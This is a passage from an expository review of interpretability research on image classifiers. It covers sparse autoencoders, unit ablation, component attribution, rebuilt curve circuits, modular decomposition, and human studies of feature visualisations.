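Gorton first trained autoencoders on single branches of InceptionV1's layers to save computing power, expecting each feature to stay within one branch. Each branch in a layer has its own kernel size. A later experiment on the whole mixed3b layer contradicted this expectation. Even the feature most concentrated in the five-by-five branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there, and many features seemed to be spread over several branches. The curve features were among the most concentrated. The features found earlier remain valid, but an autoencoder trained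 on one branch will miss others.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended this to the middle layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e. Its autoencoders keep the 32 strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero. They train only on reconstruction error, without a sparsity penalty. This helps avoid dead features, which can make up most of a large autoencoder.

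Bozoukov found that most features in the five-by-five branches responded to complex shapes in mixed4a and to animals from mixed4b onwards. Many in mixed4b and mixed4c responded to animals in a particular pose or part of the image, while many in mixed4d and mixed4e responded to particular species. Colour features in mixed4d were largely in a one-by-one branch, which makes sense because a colour has no spatial pattern.

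If this holds up, the architecture's divisions have some meaning, and a branch would be a larger part that can be described in a few words. But the specialisation is partial, as animal-part features in mixed4d typically had 40% to 60% of their weight in the five-by-five branch. Bozoukov gives examples of the trend without classifying all the features. The training data came from the ten positions in each image with the largest activations. This saves computing power but leaves out most backgrounds, so the method may have missed features that respond to them.

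### Do two autoencoders find the same features?

If a feature is part of the network, another autoencoder trained on the same activations should find it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models by changing only the random seed, which determines the autoencoder's starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active, as Bozoukov's do, depended more on the seed than those with a sparsity penalty like Gorton's. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a definitive list of what the model uses.

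Small autoencoders seem more consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match of 93.3% over five seeds, also on a language model but with only 15 features. With so few features, the autoencoder can learn only broad categories, and there are fewer ways to define them.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the autoencoders are trained. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes it to the freedom to rescale features and to the use of separate weights for detecting a feature and writing it back. A modified training method made a language model's features considerably more consistent between seeds. The paper also warns that "archetypal" autoencoders, a variant proposed for the same purpose, appear stable because every run starts from the same weights.

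*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features that didn't reappear individually in another run still covered the same region of activation space as a group, much as two people can agree on a plane but draw different axes on it. If this comparison is right, an autoencoder would reliably find the region, but the individual features, which people label, would depend partly on chance. The paper also cites evidence that automatic methods can produce plausible labels even for random features, so a convincing label doesn't show that a feature is reproducible.

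None of these four studies used a convolutional network, and image features may be more or less stable. Gorton's curve features have some independent support, because they fit into a family that researchers had already found without an autoencoder, and similar features appeared at three values of $\lambda$. Bozoukov's animal features don't yet have this kind of support. It would be worth retraining both sets of autoencoders with other seeds.

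### Responding to a feature and using it

All of these methods except reading the weights examine what activates a unit or direction, but they don't test how the network uses the activation. Suppose the four-pixel network had a third kernel, (1, 1), which responds to overall brightness, and the output layer multiplied its result by zero. An image synthesised to activate this kernel would be uniformly bright, the brightest rows would activate it most, and any reasonable labelling method would label it a brightness detector. The label would be correct, but removing the kernel wouldn't change the network's score.

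Feature visualisation provides causal evidence, as Olah and colleagues point out, because changing the image changes the activation. But it tests only how the image affects the unit, not how the unit affects the prediction. In the four-pixel network, the output weights alone show that the third kernel is useless. But in InceptionV1, a unit in mixed3b affects the class scores by a huge number of routes through later layers, and these effects can reinforce each other or cancel out.

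Zhou and colleagues found that networks with more object detectors tended to do better when reused for other image tasks. This doesn't show that the detectors caused the better performance, because the same training data could produce both good features and readable units. In the earlier paper, the network that best recognised human actions had fewer object detectors than a version of the same architecture trained on scenes.

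Some evidence also suggests that readable units are less important than they look. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that removing units selective for a single class reduced a network's overall accuracy no more than removing other units did.

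## Intervening on networks: removing, rebuilding and extracting parts

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that selective units matter no more than others. If this is right, one can't safely infer from a unit's response to beds that the network uses it to recognise bedrooms. Ablation tests this inference directly. A researcher forces the unit to output zero for every image, leaves the rest of the network unchanged, and measures what gets worse.

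### Removing units and averaging the damage

Morcos and colleagues tested a small network without convolutions trained on MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on one class and 2 on the rest has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1.

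They then removed units and measured how much the network's average error on test images rose. In the digit network, selectivity had almost no correlation with this rise (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units mattered less, but nearly all of this came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, too, removing selective units did no more harm than removing other units.

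Morcos and colleagues also trained some networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. These networks lost accuracy faster than ordinary ones as more units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images also withstood removals better than the five that did worst. Heavy dependence on single units therefore seemed to be a sign of memorising. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that synthesising images for single units might mislead people about how a network works. But they had measured selectivity for classes, and they said the result might not apply to units selective for features, such as curve detectors.

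### Counting the damage class by class

Zhou, Bau and two co-authors repeated the removals in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but measured the effect on each class separately. One unit in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

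Each class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. Youth hostels and bedrooms together contribute (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.10 points, roughly half of the total. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, a drop that lowers the average by only 0.14 points.

The apparent conflict with Morcos and colleagues comes from this averaging. Zhou's team found that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, as in the earlier work, but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. Overall accuracy is a sensible measure of which units the network can do without, but a bad measure of what a unit does, because it averages the effect over hundreds of classes that don't depend on it.

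For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. This figure needs a control, because the worst of 365 classes will show some drop by luck alone, and 10 points is only 20 of a class's 200 test images. Zhou's team rotated the layer's axes at random, as in the earlier labelling experiment, and removed the new directions one at a time. The drops in the worst-hit class were smaller than for the original units, so luck can't be the whole explanation.

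They also tested whether a unit's label predicts which class its removal hurts most. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks to predict that class from each unit's match with the labelled concepts. On the units of two other networks, the classifier was right 38.67% of the time. Although it was wrong for most units, this is far better than guessing among 365 classes, and it is some of the best evidence that labels are informative about how a network uses its units.

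In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed units in groups as well as singly. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, trained on the same kinds of place, by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a given class. For ski resorts, the top four units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results for larger groups.

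| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other places | Choosing among all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The ski resort result is typical. On average across all classes, removing a class's top 20 units left accuracy at 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

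Bau and colleagues ranked the units without using their labels, so it is informative that the labels of the top four fit ski resorts so well. The 77.7% is easier to misread, because most other places look nothing like a ski resort. Twenty units may be enough to tell mountain scenery from kitchens and offices, but not a ski resort from a mountain village.

### What a removal leaves open

A successful ablation shows that a network relies on a unit to recognise some class, but not that the unit has been labelled correctly. The unit that Bau and colleagues labelled "snow" might respond to any large pale surface, and removing it would still lower the network's accuracy on images of ski resorts.

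Researchers could test labels more directly on a generator than on a classifier, which outputs only scores. A generator is a convolutional network that runs in the opposite direction and turns a list of random numbers into a picture, so they could see what was missing when they removed units. In a generator that draws churches, they removed the 20 units that best matched trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures, while the buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. When the researchers forced 20 door units on, the generator added doors to buildings, but almost never to trees or the sky. The labels were therefore good descriptions of what the units do in the generator, although other units must draw the remaining trees, and a door unit's effect depends on what the rest of the network is drawing around it.

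An ablation that does no damage is also hard to interpret. Suppose the four-pixel network had a spare copy of its rising kernel and used the larger of the two results. Removing either copy would leave the score for the row 1, 3, 2, 0 at 7, and someone who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both would lower the score to 3. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites this kind of redundancy as a reason why single-unit ablation studies can mislead, and notes that in one study selective units looked useful only when several were removed together.

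Training can also move a function to another layer. Zhou's team trained a version of AlexNet with dropout, which switched off a random half of the channels in the last convolutional layer at each step. Removing one of these channels after training did much less damage than usual to the worst-hit class, and far fewer of the channels had a clear label. But removing a channel from the layer before did more damage than usual. Someone who studied only the last layer could have wrongly concluded that the network had no specialised parts.

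The value that replaces the activation also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a channel at its average did more damage than setting it to zero. After a ReLU, many channels are zero most of the time, so zero can be the more ordinary value. But channel 22 of CaffeNet, for example, is usually strongly active somewhere in the image, so setting it to zero gives the later layers a combination of inputs they rarely or never received in training. The resulting errors could come from losing the information in channel 22 or from the later layers handling unfamiliar input badly, and a drop in accuracy alone can't separate the two.

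Even a clean result concerns only the network as trained, and doesn't show whether a network needs selective units to do the task. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a penalty on class selectivity to the training objective. They found that networks don't need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it can impair them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) qualifies this with evidence that selectivity matters during the first few passes through the training data.

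These results are consistent with the class-by-class ones. A trained network can depend on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms even though another network, trained differently, would recognise them just as well without one. That dependence is the relevant fact for transparency, because the aim is to understand the network one has. But a network that performs well will not necessarily have readable units.

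### Predicting what a removal will do

If someone understands how the parts of a network combine, they should be able to predict what will happen when several go missing at once. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, turned this into a measurable task. Their method, COAR, treats each convolutional filter as a component and gives it a score for one particular image. The scores have to predict the network's output after the removal of any set of filters $C'$:

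$$f(C')\approx b+\sum_{i\notin C'} w_i$$

Here $f$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class, so the network classifies the image correctly when $f$ is positive. The number $w_i$ is filter $i$'s contribution, and $b$ is a constant.

To find the contributions, Shah and colleagues set a random selection of filters to zero, run the image through the remaining network, and record $f$. After many repetitions, they fit the $w_i$ by ordinary linear regression. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they used 100,000 runs, each with 5% of its 22,720 filters (1,136) set to zero. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they used 50,000 runs, each with 10% of its 2,306 filters set to zero. They also applied the method to a vision transformer, which classifies images with attention layers. In that case, the components were rows of weight matrices.

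The filters interact through many layers of ReLUs, so it is not obvious that a sum of fixed contributions should work. Shah and colleagues tested it on random selections that they had not used in the fitting. On all three networks, the predicted outputs correlated strongly with the measured ones. Four alternative methods gave lower correlations, including removing one filter at a time and adding up the effects.

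The spare kernel shows why many random removals can be more informative than single ones. Removing one copy has no effect while the other is present, so the simple method gives both copies a contribution of zero. If each copy is missing in a tenth of the runs, independently of the other, regression gives each a contribution of 0.4, because a copy makes a difference of 4 only in the tenth of runs where the other is missing. COAR would therefore show that both copies matter, but it would predict a drop of 0.8 when both are missing, while the true drop is 4.

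When 5% of the filters are missing at random, any given pair is missing together in only about one run in 400. A high correlation over random selections is therefore compatible with large errors for a few badly chosen combinations. This problem led Goodfire's team to search for harmful masks in parameter decomposition.

Editing is a harder test in this respect, because it relies on a deliberately chosen set of filters. To make a network forget a class, for example, one would look for filters with large contributions to images of that class and small ones elsewhere, and set them to zero. Shah and colleagues report that COAR's scores made it possible to edit networks for five purposes without further training:

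- correcting individual errors
- forgetting a class
- improving accuracy on groups of images that a network handles badly
- locating the filters behind a planted backdoor
- making a network harder to mislead with words written in the image

A filter is a group of parameters, so COAR does split a prediction among the parameters, and the split is good enough to act on. The parts are separable, but COAR doesn't show what each filter detects or why it helps. For each image, it produces a list of thousands of numbers, much like the list of pixel contributions. COAR also shares a limitation with other ablation methods. As Shah and colleagues point out, setting a filter to zero does not remove it from the network, and COAR predicts how the network responds to the unusual activations that follow.

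### Rebuilding the curve detectors

A better test of an explanation is to rebuild the part using only the explanation and see whether it works. *Curve Circuits* did this for the curve detectors of InceptionV1. Cammarata and colleagues traced how earlier layers build up from lines and edges to these detectors. One of the team then wrote a small program that set the weights of a new network according to this account, without copying any from InceptionV1. The new network had hundreds of units over five layers.

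The pattern of weights between two curve detectors rotates with their orientation, so one rule, applied at each orientation, sets the weights for the whole family without specifying each one separately.

Cammarata and colleagues then showed both networks drawings of curves with a range of radii and orientations. The handwritten detectors responded approximately as the natural ones did. This supports the account of the circuit, because a plausible but mistaken account would be unlikely to produce working weights. The result also meets the pen-and-paper test of transparency for one small part of a network, since someone who had studied the circuit could write down weights that do much the same job without having the original ones.

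The handwritten version handled colours and textures less well. So some of the small, irregular weights that the rule leaves out are probably useful, and the explanation covers the circuit's main function but not all of it. Drawn curves are also the easiest case, and agreement on them does not measure how much of InceptionV1's accuracy on photographs the handwritten detectors would restore if they replaced the originals.

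The main obstacle to doing this more widely is how much work it takes. Curves follow a simple geometric rule, and the team had already spent months studying the detectors. Nobody has such a rule for fur, and a polysemantic unit would need several.

### Cutting out a module for each class

The experiments so far test small parts of a network, but one can also try to cut the whole network into pieces that work alone. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, made one module for each class that only decides whether an image belongs to that class. Following software engineering practice, they wanted developers to be able to replace the module for a mishandled class with a better one without retraining everything else.

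To build a module that recognises cats, for example, Pan and Rajan run training images of cats through the network and remove every position in every channel that stays at or below zero for all of them. The resulting module would label every image a cat, so they also run an equal number of images from the other classes and restore the positions that these activate. Finally, they keep the "cat" output, merge all the other outputs into a single "not cat" output by averaging their weights, and work backwards through the network to remove the parts that contribute only to "not cat".

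The method masks positions instead of deleting weights because a convolutional network applies the same kernel at every position. Deleting a weight that is useless for recognising cats in one corner of the image would delete it everywhere. The modules therefore divide up the network's activations but still share its kernels, so they separate its computations without separating its parameters. Sharing weights keeps the network compact but makes it hard to give each class its own weights.

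Pan and Rajan tried this on three ResNets and three datasets. The reassembled modules were on average 1.77 percentage points less accurate than the original networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 0.1 points for the 20-layer network (from 87.1% to 87.0%) but by 6.7 points for the 32-layer one (from 85.3% to 78.6%). Building new classifiers from existing modules lowered accuracy by 2.3% on average, and replacing modules lowered it by 0.5%.

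However, the modules are not very separate. Their average overlap with the original network was 0.63, where 1 would mean that nothing had been removed. If two modules each keep 63% of the network, they must have at least 26% of it in common, and they probably share much more. For the 20-layer network, which lost almost no accuracy, the average overlap was 0.75, so two modules of average size share at least half of the network.

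### Testing modules at the decision boundary

A network's behaviour can also change without affecting its accuracy, so Lee and colleagues judge a decomposition by how often it disagrees with the original network on inputs near the decision boundary. In their 2026 experiments, they allowed disagreement on at most 10% of these inputs. They also required any two components to overlap by no more than 0.5, and each component to be at least 30% smaller than the original.

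Nobody can compute the distance to the boundary exactly in a large network, so Lee and colleagues use the gap between the two highest class scores and count the fifth of inputs with the smallest gaps as close to the boundary. Their procedure, SAVED, starts with one component per class, each a full copy of the network. It creates inputs close to the boundary by altering an example until its label changes, then repeatedly taking the midpoint between two versions with different labels. It uses these and ordinary examples to learn which neurons or channels each component can do without. The target is to remove half of them, and the remaining weights stay unchanged. It then recombines the components by choosing the class with the highest score, and checks the result against the thresholds.

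| Network | Task | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small (language transformer) | DBPedia-14, text in 14 classes | 5.2% | 0.36 | Pass |
| BERT-small (language transformer) | AG News, text in 4 classes | 21.3% | 0.40 | Fail |
| ResNet-34 (convolutional network) | CIFAR-10 | Above the limit | Within the limit | Fail |
| DeiT-small (vision transformer) | CIFAR-10 | Above the limit | Within the limit | Fail |

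The vision transformer came closer than the convolutional network, but its components' predictions still differed from the original model's too often. Lee and colleagues could make the image classifiers' components more faithful by removing individual weights instead of whole channels or neurons, but then the components overlapped almost completely. In an extreme case, with BERT on DBPedia-14, one such method produced components that classified only 1% of inputs near the boundary differently from the original, but their overlap was 0.99, so they were practically the same network. No setting they tried on the ResNet met both requirements.

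Lee and colleagues interpret these results to mean that language transformers keep the information about each class in fairly separate places, whereas image classifiers spread it over features that many classes share. This is plausible, but the evidence for a general difference between language and vision is limited to one pass in two attempts on text and failures on a single set of images. The failure on AG News shows that language transformers don't always divide up neatly. DeiT, an image transformer, also failed, which suggests that convolution isn't what prevents image classifiers from dividing neatly. Lee and colleagues report whether each image classifier passed but not the underlying percentages, so it is unclear how far the ResNet was from passing.

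Class may be the wrong basis for dividing a network. Bau and colleagues found that the units important to the most classes were also those that best matched a labelled concept. A snow detector, for example, could help recognise ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so the component for each of these classes would need it. If most of a network's units were shared in this way, the components would overlap too much to pass the test, even if a person could understand every unit. The ResNet's failure is therefore good evidence that it doesn't divide easily into a separate recogniser for each class, but much weaker evidence that its parts have no meaning.

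## Testing people: whether seeing features helps them predict a network

People can understand a unit even if it is hard to separate from the rest of the network. Ablation can't show whether they do, because removing a unit does the same damage whether or not anyone understands it. Some researchers have therefore run experiments on people. The easiest is to ask them whether a description of the network's features seems right. A harder one is to ask them to predict what the network will do, then check their predictions.

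### Judging whether a description fits

Kuwajima and colleagues ran the easier kind of experiment in 2019. For each of CaffeNet's predictions, they began with a "structural feature analysis", a list of up to three channels in the last convolutional layer that contributed to the prediction. Each listed channel had to be unusually active on the image and among the five channels most often active on training images of the predicted class. As a check, they removed channels from the network. Accuracy on a sample class fell quickly when they removed the channels most often active for that class, but held up well when they removed channels at random.

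The researchers then used linguistic feature analysis to describe the listed channels in words. An annotator looked at training images that activated each channel, with the relevant regions marked, and described them in their own words. The researchers merged labels that meant the same thing and split labels that covered different things. The annotator then sorted the channels again using the revised labels, and the researchers and annotator repeated these steps to refine the result. For a photograph of a sorrel horse, the three channels had the labels "animal legs", "human legs, animal legs or beige" and "animals, furs or brown".

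Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, answered two questions about these descriptions. The first was whether the listed attributes were relevant to the image or part of it, judged without seeing the network's label. The second was whether an object with those attributes would belong to the predicted class, judged without seeing the image. Twenty workers answered each question for each image, and with ten images from each of 32 classes, this came to 12,800 tasks. On average, 75% of workers agreed that the description fitted the image and 70% that it fitted the label. These averages include images that the network misclassified, for which agreement varied much more.

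Some of the descriptions help explain the network's mistakes. CaffeNet classified a photograph of a brambling, a small bird, as a snake, and one of the listed attributes was "squiggle". The bird was standing near roof tiles in a squiggly pattern. In another case, the network correctly identified a baseball with a probability of 1.0, but workers saw little connection between the listed attributes and baseballs.

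The overall agreement figures are hard to interpret because Kuwajima and colleagues don't report showing workers the description of a different image for comparison. A description like "Animals, furs or brown" would fit a large share of photographs. Agreement of 75% would be a poor result if mismatched descriptions also got 65%, but a very good one if they got 10%.

Another problem with the question about labels is that the researchers chose the channels partly because they were often active for the predicted class. The descriptions would therefore tend to fit the label even if those channels played little part in this particular prediction.

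More fundamentally, a worker who judges that a description fits can't be wrong in a way the experiment would detect. In a prediction task, the network supplies the right answer, and a plausible but mistaken description will sometimes lead people to the wrong one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, builds this into a measure of how useful an explanation is:

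$$\text{utility}=P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{explanation})-P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

The subtraction matters because people can often guess well without any explanation.

### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well people can predict activations inside InceptionV1. They believed no one had measured this for a convolutional network before. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, and had to choose which of two new photographs also strongly activated it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

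The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. A control condition had no reference images. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part, and the experiment covered 45 units.

Participants did little better than chance without reference images and were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, so feature visualisations do contain useful information about units. But with photographs they were right 92% of the time, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster and with more confidence. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped more than the synthetic images.

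A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, produced a larger gap. In the same nine-image condition, accuracy was 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy was 64% and 73%. Participants were more accurate with photographs in all four ways of presenting the images.

Ten of the 23 participants were experts, and they did no better than the other 13. This makes it easier to recruit participants for later studies, but it also suggests that the task has little to do with understanding how a convolutional network works, since a person who doesn't know what a kernel is can still look for a resemblance between pictures.

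The first experiment also addressed the common suspicion that published feature visualisations look good because researchers choose the best ones. Nine of its 45 units were hand-picked as easy to interpret, mostly from examples in *Feature Visualization*. Participants did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen units, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With so few hand-picked units, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

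Participants found some of the synthetic images intuitive, but others matched nothing they could name, and a few people found them exhausting to look at. Borowski and colleagues reported that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and couldn't tell how the participants had done it. A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the participant could have said what the unit responds to.

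### Why extreme activations make the task easier

Borowski and colleagues wanted to estimate how much feature visualisations could help at most, so they made the choice as easy as possible. For each unit, they ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly each photograph activated it. In the nine-image conditions, the right answer came from the top 110 and the wrong answer from the bottom 20.

With such a large contrast, participants can choose correctly with only a rough idea of what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to fur but a participant thinks it responds to dogs, the participant will still correctly choose a photograph of a shaggy dog over one of a bus. Only a closer comparison, such as a short-haired dog against a fur coat, would reveal the mistake, and such a pair is unlikely among the most extreme photographs.

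Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how much the result depends on this. They repeated the task on two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other, called CLIP, on 400 million images with captions. They kept the reference images as extreme as before but made the two photographs people chose between less extreme. In the mildest change, they drew these photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very end. An image at that level still activates the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 images do.

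Accuracy fell sharply, to close to 50% with synthetic images. It also dropped a lot with photographs, and fell further as the researchers moved to the 95th and 85th percentiles. Some units that were easy to predict in the original task became hard, while accuracy fell much less for others, so a good score on extreme images doesn't reliably show that people understand the unit more generally.

The harder version would be unfair if a unit responded strongly to one thing and moderately to another, because references from the extreme would show only the first. To check for this, Zimmermann and colleagues looked at how activations are distributed and found a single peak with a smooth tail and no separate cluster of extreme images. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, because responses to two different things can overlap and form a single smooth curve. Extreme images can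 also leave out much of what a unit does. Curve detector 3b:379, for example, usually responds only weakly, so a participant who had seen only the images that activate it most would know little about its other responses.

### Why photographs may have done so well

The photographs had an advantage unrelated to explaining the unit, because participants also had to choose between photographs, and the strongly activating one often resembled the references in several ways at once. A participant who saw several of the clocks that activate 3b:379 would correctly choose another clock over a forest, even if they thought the unit detects clocks. The synthetic image of a curve shows more accurately what the unit detects, but it requires the participant to notice that the clock has a curved edge.

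Borowski and colleagues answered a version of this objection by arguing that natural images are the right test because the purpose of explaining a unit is mainly to understand how it behaves on them. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict which photographs activate a unit, but less convincing if the aim is to understand which property of the photographs activates it, because participants in this task can choose the right answer for the wrong reason.

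### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Such comments from reviewers and audiences led the same group to design a new experiment. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants two copies of one photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part, and asked them which copy activated the unit more. Both copies showed the same clock, so recognising a clock was no longer enough. Participants had to know which part of the picture activated the unit.

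The photograph was one that strongly activated an InceptionV1 unit. The researchers tried every position for a patch of 90 by 90 pixels, then used the position that lowered the activation most and the one that lowered it least. In all, 323 crowdworkers took part. Five conditions, each with 50 workers, differed in the reference images:

- nine synthetic images
- nine photographs
- five photographs and four synthetic images
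- nine photographs, blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most to the unit
- no reference images

If feature visualisations isolate what causes a unit to respond, they should have a clear advantage over photographs here. A photograph of a dog contains both eyes and a face, and someone who has seen only photographs may not know which of the two makes the unit respond. A synthetic image could show only an eye.

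Participants were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images (the paper's summary gives 68%), between 66% and 67% with the other three kinds of reference image, and 60% with no reference images. The small gain from having reference images was statistically significant, but the differences between the kinds of image were not.

On the utility measure, the visualisations gave a gain of about 7 percentage points in this task, compared with about 30 in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues. The difference suggests that participants in that earlier experiment learned much more about what kind of picture activates a unit than about which part of the picture it responds to.

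Participants without reference images beat chance because covering the main object in a photograph usually matters more than covering the background. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible gives the right answer 63% of the time, as does always choosing the copy whose patch hides the less varied area, such as plain sky. The visualisations improved on these simple rules by only about four percentage points.

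Carelessness among the crowdworkers doesn't explain the result. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. Two of them also did the whole task on all the images and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, though they were probably as motivated and well informed as any participant could be.

The task may explain some of it, because a large square is a crude way to remove a feature. If a unit responds to fur and fur fills the picture, covering one part of the animal has much the same effect as covering another, so even someone who understands the unit perfectly might have little basis for choosing between them. Participants tended to do better when the two patches' effects on the activation differed more. They also did much better on some units than on others. One of the easy units seemed to respond to something yellow and black, which was clearly visible in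 both the references and the test images. The main trials used only 18 units, so a different selection could shift the averages somewhat.

### Synthetic images for deeper networks

These experiments tested one method of making synthetic images, which its developers had tuned for InceptionV1. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) argued in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that this method fails on more recent networks. Its images for those networks contain far more fine, high-frequency detail than photographs do and become impossible to interpret.

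Their alternative, called MACO, also describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is how strong it is, and a phase, which is how far it is shifted. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural photographs and optimises only the phases:

$$\varphi^{*}=\arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the fixed list of magnitudes, $\varphi$ is the list of phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. The function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how strongly the image activates the chosen unit, and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise. The optimiser can't fill the image with fine noise, because it can't make the high-frequency waves stronger. It can still move edges and shapes around, because their positions depend mostly on phase.

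Fel and colleagues tested whether MACO's images help people by recruiting 191 participants for a covered-patch task like the one from 2021. They excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. The networks were VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Participants saw MACO's images (with or without a mask that fades out unimportant areas), images made with the older method, or no images. Every unit tested was in the output layer, where each unit's activation is the score of one class, such as peacock, broccoli or cowboy boot.

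The results are in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the chance of a right answer. Compared with no images, MACO's images raised the log-odds by 0.69 with the mask and by 0.92 without it. If people were right 60% of the time without images, these gains would bring them to about 75% and 79%. Both versions also helped significantly more than the older method, whose advantage over no images wasn't statistically significant. Judging from the reported differences, that advantage was about 0.26, which would raise 60% to about 66%. This is close to the result of the 2021 experiment, so the older method may have helped here too, but too little for this study to detect reliably.

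MACO's result is encouraging because it shows that a better feature visualisation method can help people considerably more. But the result covers only units that are unusually easy to understand. A successful image for the broccoli unit looks like broccoli, so a participant who recognises it knows what to look for in the photograph. A channel in a middle layer may not respond to anything that has a name. Fel and colleagues also used MACO to picture such channels, but didn't include any in the experiment with people.

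Excluding participants who scored well below chance may have made the images look more helpful than they were. Such scores could come from misunderstanding the instructions, but they are also what one would expect if the images misled participants into repeatedly choosing the wrong copy.

The placement of the patches strongly affects the results of such experiments. In a pilot study with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed one patch where it reduced the activation least, as in the 2021 experiment. This patch often covered only background, and participants without any images were right 83% of the time. The researchers therefore moved it to a different object or a different part of the same object. Because studies place patches differently, one can compare conditions within a study but not raw accuracy between studies.

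### Are newer networks easier to predict?

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether units are easier to read in networks that are larger or trained on more data. There was reason to hope so, because a network with more units has less need to put several features into one, and networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's. The study used the original task, choosing between two photographs, on nine image classifiers. The oldest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022 with 89 million. The others included two vision transformers, and two of the nine models had been trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of those answers passed every quality check.

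With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were slightly harder. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to predict from photographs. With synthetic images, participants' predictions seemed to get worse as the models' accuracy rose.

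Photographs again helped people more than synthetic images did for every model the researchers tested with both. A ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to mislead a network) came closest to being an exception. Synthetic images helped people more with this model than with the ordinary ResNet-50, but still far less than photographs did.

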